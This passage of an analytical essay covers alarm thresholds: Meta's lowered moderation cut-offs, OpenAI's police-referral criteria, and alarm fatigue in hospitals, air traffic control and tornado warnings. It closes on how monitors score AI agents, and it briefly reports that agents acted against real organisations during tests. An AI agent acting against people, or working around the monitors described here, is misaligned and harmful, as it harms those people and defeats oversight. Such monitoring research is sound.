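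The lower threshold for the Palestinian territories, 25%, needs its own justification. Under the reported settings, Meta would hide a comment rated at 30% if it came from there, but not if it came from a part of the region with the 40% threshold. If each kind of error does as much harm there as elsewhere, this makes sense only if a comment rated at 25% there is as likely to be hostile as one rated at 40% elsewhere. The true odds of hostility at a given score would then have to be twice as high there. That could happen if the software tended to underrate hostility in Palestinian Arabic. But a classifier that misjudges a dialect probably also has a lower d′ for it, and lowering the threshold of a weak classifier hides many more harmless comments for each hostile one it catches.

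### Two removals that the Oversight Board reversed

The first post removed was an Instagram video from the second week of November. It showed people, including a child who appeared to be dead, lying injured or lifeless after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City, and the caption condemned the attack. Meta's software removed the video under its rules on graphic violence, which ban footage of visible internal organs. When the user appealed, software rejected the appeal as well, because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rules. No person reviewed either decision. After the board picked the case, Meta admitted that it couldn't tell whether the video showed any organs, and restored the video behind a warning screen.

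The Oversight Board suggested that the lower threshold may have contributed to the error. That is possible, but the rejected appeal is evidence against it. If the classifiers were highly confident, the software might have removed the video at the old threshold too. The decision doesn't give the classifiers' score, which would show whether the lower threshold made a difference.

The Oversight Board described two other faults that explain the removal better. The rule about internal organs didn't let reviewers choose a warning screen, even for posts that condemned violence, and Meta's software didn't appear to be set up to add one in such cases. A classifier's score for how graphic a video is doesn't distinguish posts that condemn the violence from posts that celebrate it, so its d′ for that distinction is close to zero. A higher threshold would have kept posts like this one up only by also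 leaving up equally graphic posts that Meta had good reason to remove.

The second removal involved a Facebook video posted about a week after the attack, in which a woman begs her kidnappers not to kill her. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* explains that Meta banned all third-party footage showing the moment of such an attack on visible victims, even when people shared it to condemn the attackers. Meta had put a copy of the video in a matching bank, a library of known videos that software uses to find and remove further copies. The software checks whether two videos are the same and doesn't use classifier scores, so Meta's lower thresholds for those scores probably played no part in the removal.

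The board found that this removal had followed the rule then in force, but it criticised Meta for being slow to change the rule after hostages' families began sharing such videos to draw attention to their relatives. Around 20 October Meta began allowing them, but only from accounts on a list that guarantees extra human review, because it wasn't sure it had enough reviewers for everyone else. On 16 November it extended the exception to all users, for new posts only.

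Neither case, then, clearly shows that the lower thresholds caused a false alarm. The board also picked the two cases because they raised important questions, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Meta must have removed some harmless posts because of the lower thresholds. The board accepted that the change made such mistakes more likely but didn't estimate how many there were.

Meta reduced the harm from some mistaken removals by withholding strikes for posts that it removed through the matching banks. A removal normally brings a strike against the account, and several strikes can lead to restrictions or a suspension. The best threshold is lower when false alarms do less harm, so it makes sense to withhold penalties when lowering a threshold. But the decisions describe Meta doing this only for the matching banks, not for the classifiers whose thresholds it had lowered. Users who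 were spared a strike also still lost their posts. The Oversight Board concluded that withholding strikes helped but did not do enough to protect people who were documenting possible abuses.

### A temporary setting

Meta intended the lower thresholds to be temporary. On 11 December, 65 days after the attack, it still hadn't restored them.

By then some of the original reasons had weakened. The Oversight Board pointed out that the situation in Gaza in November differed from the first days after 7 October, when terrorists were using social media to broadcast their atrocities. Journalists had little access to Gaza and internet connections were unreliable, so videos by ordinary people had become more valuable as evidence. In the formula's terms, one kind of harmful post had probably become rarer, and wrongly removing a harmless post did more damage. Both are reasons for a higher threshold in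 November than in October. But the fighting was still producing a great deal of graphic material, so they don't show that Meta should have fully restored the old settings. An expiry date would at least have forced Meta to decide whether to keep the lower thresholds.

In January 2025 Meta announced a move in the other direction. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the company would require much more confidence before its software removed a post. The software would search on its own only for illegal material and serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, and would wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. Kaplan estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, acknowledged that the trade-off was that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

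Meta's decision shows that thresholds can rise as well as fall. The company had faced years of complaints about wrongful removals, many from American conservatives, and it announced the decision two months after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The decision fits Kac's model, in which a threshold rises when the observer hears mostly about false alarms, but a wish to please the new administration would have produced the same result. Kaplan's estimate covers the whole company at a point more than a year later, so it can't replace the missing error rate from 2023.

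### The account that OpenAI banned in June 2025

OpenAI checks ChatGPT conversations for users who may be planning violence. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated tools, including classifiers and blocklists, first flag a conversation or an account. Trained staff then read it in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police only when the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

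A case can pass the earlier stages without being reported to the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described one such case from June 2025 in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. The automated system detected an account, and human reviewers considered whether it had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't report it because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". The Wall Street Journal later reported that the account had set off a debate inside the company, and that its leaders had decided against going to the police.

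In February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed her mother and stepbrother, then five children and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She injured 27 other people before killing herself, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (2026).

The software had already flagged the case, so a lower threshold would not have changed the decision of June 2025. The failure was in the rule for acting on flagged cases, or in how people applied it, much as with the ignored warnings before Fukushima.

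OpenAI also failed to detect the attacker's return after the ban, although it has a system for spotting banned users who come back. O'Leary wrote that the company found a second ChatGPT account only after the attacker's name became public. Harrison Dupré describes ChatGPT as the attacker's apparent confidant in the months and weeks before the murders. If so, some of those conversations probably took place on the second account, long after the ban. O'Leary doesn't mention whether the violence classifiers flagged that account too. If they didn't, their threshold could have mattered after all.

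It's also uncertain what the police could have done with the conversations in June 2025, and therefore how much harm a report would have prevented. A court may have to decide this, because British Columbia is suing OpenAI, claiming that the company could have prevented the killings.

### Looser criteria for telling the police

O'Leary sent the letter on 26 February 2026, two days after Canadian ministers met OpenAI. She wrote that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible because a dangerous user might never mention a target, a method or a time. She added that, under these criteria, OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today.

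According to the letter, the work on the criteria took place "several months ago". If the looser rule also dates from then, the shooting did not cause it. Earlier publicity may have played a part. OpenAI's earlier post *Helping people when they need it most* explained that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* notes that the post came amid news coverage of violent incidents reportedly linked to ChatGPT, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut. However, the post described a safeguard rather than a looser rule, and O'Leary's explanation is that OpenAI had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement.

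The letter does contain some new promises made after the shooting. OpenAI said it would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and keep strengthening its referral criteria. It would also "periodically" assess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence. Assessing a threshold can mean raising it, lowering it or leaving it alone, so this promise isn't evidence that OpenAI lowered its thresholds.

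OpenAI's statement that it would now report the June account offers limited reassurance, because it tests the new criteria on a single case, chosen because its outcome is known. Almost any sufficiently loose rule would pass that test. A fairer test would count all the accounts that the new criteria would send to the police, including those of people who were writing fiction, venting anger or asking about the news, but the letter does not include that count.

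OpenAI also now has a strong financial reason to report more people. By September 2026 it faced 37 lawsuits from families affected by the shooting, as well as a lawsuit from British Columbia. In Takáts's model, banks that are fined only for failing to report will report too much once the fines are high enough. Reporting more people also carries a risk for OpenAI, since users may stop confiding in a chatbot they think will report them. O'Leary twice mentions users' privacy as a reason for care. But wrongly reporting a user harms the company much less than failing to report someone who then carries out a school shooting.

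### More than 200 referrals

In a post on 30 October 2026, OpenAI gave the first figure in this case. It said it had made "over 200" referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI didn't give the total for any earlier quarter, the number of conversations it had checked, the countries involved, or how many referrals led to an arrest or a charge.

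The figure is equivalent to slightly more than two referrals a day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI refers at most roughly one user in a million per quarter. Reports to the police are therefore very rare, even after OpenAI loosened the rule. Whether they are rare enough depends on how many users are about to attack someone, and nobody has a good estimate of that number.

Without an earlier total, the number can't show the effect of the looser criteria. Referrals could also have risen because ChatGPT gained users, because more people discussed violence with it, or because the software got better at finding such conversations. OpenAI does publish a different statistic, the number of government requests it receives for user data.

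| Requests from governments | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data other than conversations | 224 | 620 |
| Content of conversations | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 10 | 28 |

The later figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and the earlier ones from its report on the second half of 2025. They count requests from the authorities, while referrals are cases that OpenAI reports on its own initiative, so they can't serve as the missing baseline. They do show that OpenAI's dealings with the authorities can double or nearly triple in six months for reasons unrelated to its referral rule, so a similar rise in referrals would be weak evidence that the rule had changed.

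To support its claim about disrupting plots, OpenAI linked to two news reports. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom police arrested and accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

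Going by those dates, the arrest took place around 20 June and OpenAI must have made the referral before then, so the case can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter. The accusation was still in dispute, so the case isn't a proven false alarm. But if the man is innocent, a single false alarm deprived him of his freedom for almost eight weeks, which is far worse than losing an Instagram post. OpenAI has good reason to keep a much higher threshold for calling the police than Meta needs for hiding a comment.

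Police referrals are also unusually hard to evaluate afterwards. A reviewer can look at a harmless post that Meta removed and see the mistake. But when the police visit someone who then never attacks anyone, the outcome looks the same whether the referral prevented an attack or was a false alarm. Counting arrests doesn't fully solve this, because people can be charged over threats they would never have carried out.

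The same post announced milder responses. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. These actions can reasonably have a lower threshold than a police referral, since a mistake does the user much less harm. Other new limits don't depend on an estimate of violent intent. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons even when their questions look harmless, and every user will get less detail about past mass attacks.

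OpenAI promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with one on July to December 2026. Rijo notes that the company did not commit to publishing referral counts by country, account bans, or the number of conversations it ends automatically. If the first report includes referrals, it could show whether the number rose between the third and fourth quarters of 2026. It would not include a figure from before the change, because the looser criteria had been in force for many months by then.

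### Cause, size, duration and error

| | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What came before the change | A war and a surge in violating posts | Advice from experts; the shooting came later |
| What became looser | Score cut-off for automatic action | Rule for telling the police |
| Size | Reported only for hiding comments: 80% to 40%, then 25% | Unpublished |
| Duration | At least 65 days | Standing policy since before February 2026 |
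| Evidence of error | Two reversed removals, neither clearly due to the lower cut-off | One disputed arrest |

Neither case clearly shows an operator lowering a software threshold because of a publicised miss. Meta lowered a threshold without such a miss. OpenAI had a publicised miss, but the only loosening it has described was to a rule that people apply, and it apparently made that change before the miss. The North American radar filters are still the closest example, though an imperfect one.

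Both companies could find out whether they moved their thresholds too far. Meta would need a random sample of the posts that scored between the old and new thresholds, which are the only ones the change affected. Reviewers could then check how many broke the rules. If 60% were harmless, Meta would know that it had removed three harmless posts for every two violations, and could decide whether that was acceptable. An average error rate for all removals would not show this, because most of them might be obvious violations that the old threshold would have caught anyway.

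OpenAI has been asked to re-examine a year of flagged messages, which would produce something similar. Applying the current criteria to them would show how many more users OpenAI would have reported. It could also avoid the problem that a prevented attack looks like a false alarm. OpenAI didn't report most of these users at the time, so in most cases no police visit prompted by OpenAI could have changed what they did next. If almost none of the newly selected users went on to hurt anyone, most of the extra referrals would have been false alarms. The review might also find someone who is still dangerous. OpenAI already had the June 2025 account in its records when it loosened its criteria, and searching old cases then might have found it before the shooting.

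## What a surge of alarms does to the people who review them

When an operator lowers a threshold, people usually have to review the extra alarms, and they may not have time for them all. They may also stop acting on alarms because they expect them to be false, or examine each one less carefully because so few are real. Simple arithmetic can show the effect of limited time. The effects on trust and care depend on human behaviour, and researchers have found clear signs of them in some settings and almost none in others.

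### More alarms than anyone can read

Review capacity is the number of alarms that reviewers can examine properly in a given time. Suppose the reviewers in the running example can examine 12,000 alarms per million AI actions and recognise every harmful action they examine. At a threshold of 2.27, the monitor raises about 11,800 alarms, so the reviewers read them all and find 77 harmful actions.

At a threshold of 1.5, the monitor raises about 66,900 alarms, of which 93 are real. The reviewers have time to check only 18% of the alarms. If they take them in no particular order, they find about 17 of the real ones. That is 60 fewer than they found before the operator lowered the threshold, a change meant to catch about 16 more harmful actions.

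If they start with the highest scores instead, they read almost exactly the same alarms as before the change and find 77 again.

| Threshold | Alarms | Real cases among them | Found in 12,000 alarms read at random | Found in the 12,000 highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1,400 | 50 | 50 (all read) | 50 (all read) |
| 2.27 | 11,800 | 77 | 77 (all read) | 77 (all read) |
| 2.0 | 22,800 | 84 | 44 | 77 |
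| 1.5 | 66,900 | 93 | 17 | 77 |
| 1.0 | 158,700 | 98 | 7 | 77 |

So the loss comes from reading unsorted alarms with a fixed capacity. Even lowering the threshold from 2.27 to 2.0 cuts the number found from 77 to 44 without sorting. Sorting prevents the loss but doesn't produce a gain, because reviewers who stop after the first 12,000 alarms don't see the extra ones. They need more time to find more than 77. Without sorting, they would have to read about 55,000 alarms at the lower threshold to match their old result.

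Sorting also requires alarms that can wait. Someone who reviews computer logs can put a week's alarms in order of seriousness before starting. But when people must respond immediately, as nurses do to heart alarms, they may miss a serious alarm because they are busy with a trivial one that came first.

Reviewers could also try to read every alarm by working faster. If a proper examination takes five minutes, 12,000 of them take 1,000 hours. Reading 66,900 alarms in the same time leaves 54 seconds for each. The reviewers would still find more than 77 harmful actions if they recognised at least 83% of the real cases at that speed. A quick look may be enough for some kinds of alarm.

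### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes two ways of trusting an alarm, compliance (acting when it sounds) and reliance (relaxing or turning to other work when it doesn't). Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens built a model on this distinction, in which false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance.

A publicised miss therefore damages reliance, since people learn that the monitor raised no alarm during a disaster. If the operator then lowers the threshold, the absence of an alarm becomes more trustworthy, but alarms become less so. In the running example, lowering the threshold from 2.27 to 1.5 cuts the share of harmful actions among those that raise no alarm from one in about 43,000 to one in about 140,000. Such actions were already very unlikely to be harmful, so reliance has little room to improve,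 but the share of alarms that are real falls from one in 150 to one in 720.

Both effects may have appeared in an experiment with student pilots. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave the pilots a tracking task that resembled flying and asked them to watch for other aircraft with the help of an alert. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with it less but performed the tracking task better. Perhaps they trusted the alert's silence more and spent less time checking for traffic themselves, or perhaps they simply let fewer alerts interrupt them.

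Compliance seems to fall gradually as alarms become less reliable. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites experiments by James Bliss which found that people respond to alarms in proportion to how likely they think the danger is. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it is a poor strategy for someone with no other information. If 75% of alarms are real, and missing a real alarm is as bad as responding to a false one, a person who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time, but one who responds to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time.

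Probability matching would miss almost all harmful actions when they are rare. At a threshold of 2.27, a reviewer who opened one alarm in 150 at random would find an average of half a harmful action. Reviewers of rare events usually examine an alarm before deciding how to respond, so they are unlikely to match probabilities this literally. But they could still open fewer alarms as false ones accumulate, even when opening every alarm would be worth the time.

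Wickens and Dixon later pooled experiments on imperfect automated aids and estimated that people do worse with an aid than without one once its reliability falls below about 70%. That figure is hard to apply to rare events, because the result depends on what reliability means. The monitor in the example classifies 98.8% of all cases correctly, but only 0.65% of its alarms are real. The comparison with having no aid also applies only where people can do the job alone. Nobody could read a million AI actions unaided, so even a monitor with very low precision can be much better than none.

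### Alarms in intensive care

Alarm fatigue is a slower, rarer or less careful response to alarms after exposure to many false ones. The best-known examples involve hospital patients' monitors. In 2010 the American press reported on the death of a patient at a prestigious hospital. The patient's monitor had raised several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The monitor had detected the problem, so a more sensitive threshold would only have produced more alarms.

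For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 beds in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) notes that one nurse often looks after several monitored patients. A nurse with two would hear an alarm about every four minutes.

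Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* (2026) cites earlier research with a similar result, in which 85–99% of alarms were false or clinically insignificant. In the nurse scientists' review, the share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm. One patient with weak electrical signals produced 45% of the alarms they checked, so the overall figure partly reflects an unusual case.

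Even a true alarm often required no treatment. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that can kill, but guidelines recommend drug treatment in hospital only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. After excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself, Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for this rhythm. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, and all 12 were life-threatening. The staff had to pick them out from roughly 3,500 ventricular tachycardia alarms. That is about one in 300, which is between the example's one in 150 and one in 720.

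Some of the alarms came from thresholds that suited the average patient but were wrong for a particular one. The hospital had lowered the threshold for a high heart rate alarm from the manufacturer's default of 150 beats a minute to 130. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135, but nobody adjusted the threshold for that patient. The patient also had a persistent irregular rhythm that kept setting off another alarm. Together with other alarms, these came to 211 an hour for six days.

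This study counted alarms but didn't record how staff responded. Other research suggests that staff often respond late or not at all. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025) cites several studies in which more than 60% of alarms received no timely response. It also cites the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals and reported 98 alarm-related injuries, including 80 deaths, for the three and a half years to June 2012.

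These figures don't prove that false alarms caused the poor responses. If nearly nine in ten alarms are false, staff who leave six in ten unanswered may be making sensible choices about which to ignore. To demonstrate fatigue, a study would have to show that staff respond worse to true alarms when false ones are more common. The deaths show that missed alarms can be fatal, but they don't show how often staff would have missed such alarms on a quieter unit. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) acknowledges that researchers lack evidence on how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue and don't agree on how to measure it.

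Much of the recent work relies on questionnaires, which can't settle whether exposure to alarms causes fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital. Those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer. This is a little surprising if exposure causes fatigue, but the sample was small, and nurses who find the alarms hardest to bear may work fewer days.

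*Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses* (2026) pooled several studies and found a correlation of 0.55 between alarm fatigue and burnout. Alarms may well wear nurses out, but exhausted nurses may also find the same alarms harder to tolerate, and a correlation can't show which came first. I find it easy to believe that 187 alarms per bed per day make nurses less responsive, but the direct evidence is weaker than much of this literature suggests.

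### Searching for something rare

A lower threshold reduces precision, so real problems make up a smaller share of the alarms reviewers see, and people tend to miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rare can by itself raise miss rates from 10% to 30–40%. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues named the effect in experiments where people searched cluttered images for target objects.

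The meta-analysis combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which about half the images contained a target with searches in which 1–30% did. When targets were rare, people's own thresholds for reporting a target rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, based on the variation between participants. Their sensitivity (d′) did not change significantly.

Experience doesn't seem to protect people from this effect. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too. The targets they look for at work are very rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the number of cancers at three or four for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

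Inattention may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. A searcher whose attention has drifted is likely to answer that nothing is there, which could look the same in the data as a stricter threshold.

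A reviewer is in effect a second detector with their own threshold, so signal detection theory can show how much of the benefit of a lower alarm threshold might disappear. Suppose reviewers have time to read every alarm and miss 10% of the real cases. Suppose also that their examination has a d′ of 3 and draws on evidence independent of the monitor's score. At an alarm threshold of 2.27, they find 69 of the 77 harmful actions. Lowering the alarm threshold to 1.5 cuts the odds that an alarm is real by a factor of 4.7. The formula for the best threshold implies that reviewers should then raise their own by ln(4.7)/3, or about 0.52, which increases their miss rate to 22%.

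The reviewers would find about 73 of the 93 real cases. Lowering the alarm threshold would therefore help them find only three or four more, compared with about 15 if they had kept their old standard. Their stricter standard is rational, because real cases make up a smaller share of the alarms and the reviewers' view of how bad each kind of mistake is hasn't changed. Showing them each alarm's score would help, because they could keep their old standard for high scores and be stricter only with low ones.

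A publicised miss may temporarily make reviewers more willing to confirm alarms. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which people searched mammograms for rare cancers and received exaggerated feedback about their misses. They became too willing to report a cancer, the reverse of the usual effect. News of a missed case also exaggerates misses, so it may affect reviewers in the same way just after an incident. Reviewers could become stricter again after thousands of alarms are confirmed to be false. In the meta-analysis, the shift towards stricter judgement was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right.

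The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, such as having two people search together and making people respond more slowly. Only one helped people detect more of the rare targets. It inserted short bursts of trials with many targets and gave feedback only during those bursts. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it lowered the searchers' thresholds.

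There are three reasons to be cautious about applying these results to alarm reviewers. Most of the experiments used target rates of 2–5%, and few went below 1%, so they provide little direct evidence about a drop from 0.65% to 0.14%. Effects also tended to be larger in smaller studies, possibly because some studies with weak results were never published. Finally, the participants searched images, whereas many reviewers read text.

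### Controllers who kept responding

Air traffic controllers receive many useless alerts too, but they don't seem to have stopped responding to the important ones. The software American controllers use predicts the paths of aircraft and raises a conflict alert when two are about to come too close. The Federal Aviation Administration commissioned a study of these alerts after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly.

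Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, compared data and voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts. Controllers at centres that handle aircraft between airports did not respond to 62% of them, and those who handle aircraft near airports did not respond to 44%. These figures are not clear evidence of alarm fatigue, because none of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error. Many alerts also ended so quickly that the problem must have resolved itself or the controller must have dealt with it beforehand. When controllers responded to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time.

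Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81–87% of conflict alerts were nuisances, meaning that the software had followed its rules correctly but the alerts were of no use to controllers. They warned that so many nuisance alerts could make controllers less responsive to genuine ones, but they didn't test whether this had happened.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested whether false alerts teach controllers to ignore the system. They examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities and judged 47% of the alerts false, though the share differed between facilities. They did not find that controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts responded more slowly to true ones or ignored more of them, and aircraft did not come too close more often at those facilities. They also found that controllers often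 acted before the alert.

This is a better test than counting unanswered alarms because it is based on responses to true alerts. Its main weakness is that five facilities may be too few to detect a relationship, and differences in traffic or staffing may have hidden one. The result also comes from a system in which about half the alerts were true. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a much worse system in West African upper airspace, where experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false. Controllers there would have far more reason to ignore an alert.

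### The dispute over tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Meteorologists call this share the false alarm ratio, which equals one minus precision. The ratio varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people in areas with more false alarms take warnings less seriously.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that false alarms might increase tornado casualties. Using casualties from 1986 to 2004, they estimated that raising an area's false alarm ratio by one standard deviation increases expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. They controlled for factors such as the tornado's intensity and how far in advance the warning came. But they didn't observe how people responded to warnings, and areas with more false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

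*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) surveyed residents within a month of a tornado warning and compared their answers with their county's false alarm ratio. Residents of counties with higher ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. If the result is read as an ordinary effect on odds, each extra ten percentage points of false alarms reduced the odds of acting by about 18%.

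The residents had little idea how common false alarms were. Nearly 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, though in most areas more than half of all warnings were false. A county's actual false alarm ratio didn't predict residents' impression of it after the researchers controlled for other factors. People can learn from experience without being able to give a number, but the result could also reflect some unmeasured difference between counties. Trainor and colleagues advise significant caution in interpreting it.

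Lim and colleagues found no such effect in four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states in 2016. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they reported having acted on a warning. Participants estimated on average that 39% of warnings were false alarms, but the average in their counties was about 87%. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have taken action, possibly because people who go to a shelter are more likely to notice when nothing happens.

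Participants mostly reacted to false alarms with relief and gratitude. About 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44% also said it would make them more critical of those warnings. Participants were predicting their own behaviour, which people don't always do accurately.

Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Trainor and colleagues asked about a recent warning, whereas participants in the later surveys may have had to recall older ones. About 30% of those participants lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false. People who see 85% false alarms may behave much like people who see 100%. In a study of floods summarised by PreventionWeb, people who believed false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, but their belief had no significant relationship with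 the actual false alarm ratio.

The threshold for tornado warnings also appears to have risen after disasters. On 27 April 2011, tornadoes in Alabama killed 252 people. Another tornado that year struck Joplin, Missouri, and later research suggested that frequent false alarms may have affected whether people there responded to the warning. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, found a sudden change in 2012. The share of tornadoes with a warning in advance fell from 70% in 2011 to about 50% in 2013–16, and the false alarm ratio also fell. Advance warnings declined most for the weakest tornadoes, which is consistent with a higher threshold.

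Brooks and Correia infer from the figures that the Weather Service had begun to put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. If the 2011 disasters were the reason, their effect was the opposite of the one that most publicised failures are supposed to have. A disaster is an argument for a lower threshold if people blame it on a missing warning, and for a higher one if they blame it on too many warnings.

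The Weather Service has official targets for both detection and false alarms, whereas the banks in Takáts's model are fined only for misses. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the Weather Service had met its false alarm target in 9 of 12 years since 2011.

In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons says reducing false alarms has merit. But his earlier study with Sutter gives little reason to expect that detecting fewer tornadoes to achieve this would save lives. They found that the harm from false alarms and the benefit of earlier warnings were about equal in size, and concluded that the Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting later warnings to get fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

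### What separates the settings

| | Intensive care | Air traffic control | Tornado warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that were false | 89% of those checked | 47% at five facilities | About 75% |
| Other ways to notice the danger | Seeing the patient | Watching the same aircraft on radar | Sometimes, by watching the sky |
| What it takes to respond | A trip to the bedside | A look at the screen or a radio call | Stopping everything to take shelter |
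| Evidence that false alarms weaken responses | Investigated deaths and nurses' reports | No sign of an effect | Conflicting |

The most convincing explanation for the difference is that controllers can see the danger for themselves. They watch the aircraft all the time and often notice a conflict before the software flags it, in which case ignoring the alert does no harm. A nurse who is with one patient can't see another patient's heart slow down, and has to depend on the alarm.

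The effort of responding probably matters too. A controller can check an alert in seconds, so checking makes sense even if half the alerts are false. Someone who must take a family to a shelter has more reason to wait for further evidence. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, 55% of participants said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before deciding whether to act on the next warning.

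People may also forgive some false alarms more easily than others. An unnecessary conflict alert can still show an air traffic controller that the software is detecting the right thing, because the two aircraft really were heading too close together. A heart alarm set off by a patient brushing their teeth doesn't reassure a nurse in this way. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable prediction that didn't come true, while 35% described a warning that had never been justified. If this explanation is right, a lower threshold damages trust less when the extra alarms are for cases that were nearly real.

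No one has tested these explanations directly across settings, and the evidence may differ partly because researchers collected it in different ways. A hospital version of the air traffic study would compare how quickly staff respond to true alarms on units with many false alarms and on units with few. Until someone does that on a large scale, the evidence for alarm fatigue in hospitals will come mainly from investigations of deaths and nurses' self-reports.

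The reviewers in the running example have less information than any of these groups. They see an AI system's action only if the monitor flags it, and more than 99% of the alarms are false at either threshold. Their position is more like that of a nurse away from the bedside than that of a controller watching a radar screen, so the air traffic result gives an operator little reason to assume that the reviewers will keep responding well.

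## Monitors that watch AI systems for misbehaviour

AI developers now monitor their own systems, especially agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and using websites. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, disclosed that agents had acted against real organisations and people during tests. In most of these cases, no live monitor seems to have been watching the agent, so there was no alarm threshold to lower in response.

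### How a monitor scores an agent

Developers can produce a score in several ways. A classifier can rate an agent's actions the way Meta's classifiers rate posts. A probe reads the numbers inside an AI model while the model processes text, and looks for patterns that tend to accompany a certain kind of content or conduct. Developers can also give a second language model a record of the agent's work and written instructions for judging it. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing the other's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them.

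According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), a detection can trigger an automated safeguard or a human review. A live monitor scores an action before it happens and can stop it, but it has to be fast, and its false alarms interrupt work. An offline monitor reads records afterwards, so it can run more slowly, but it finds harm only after the harm has begun.

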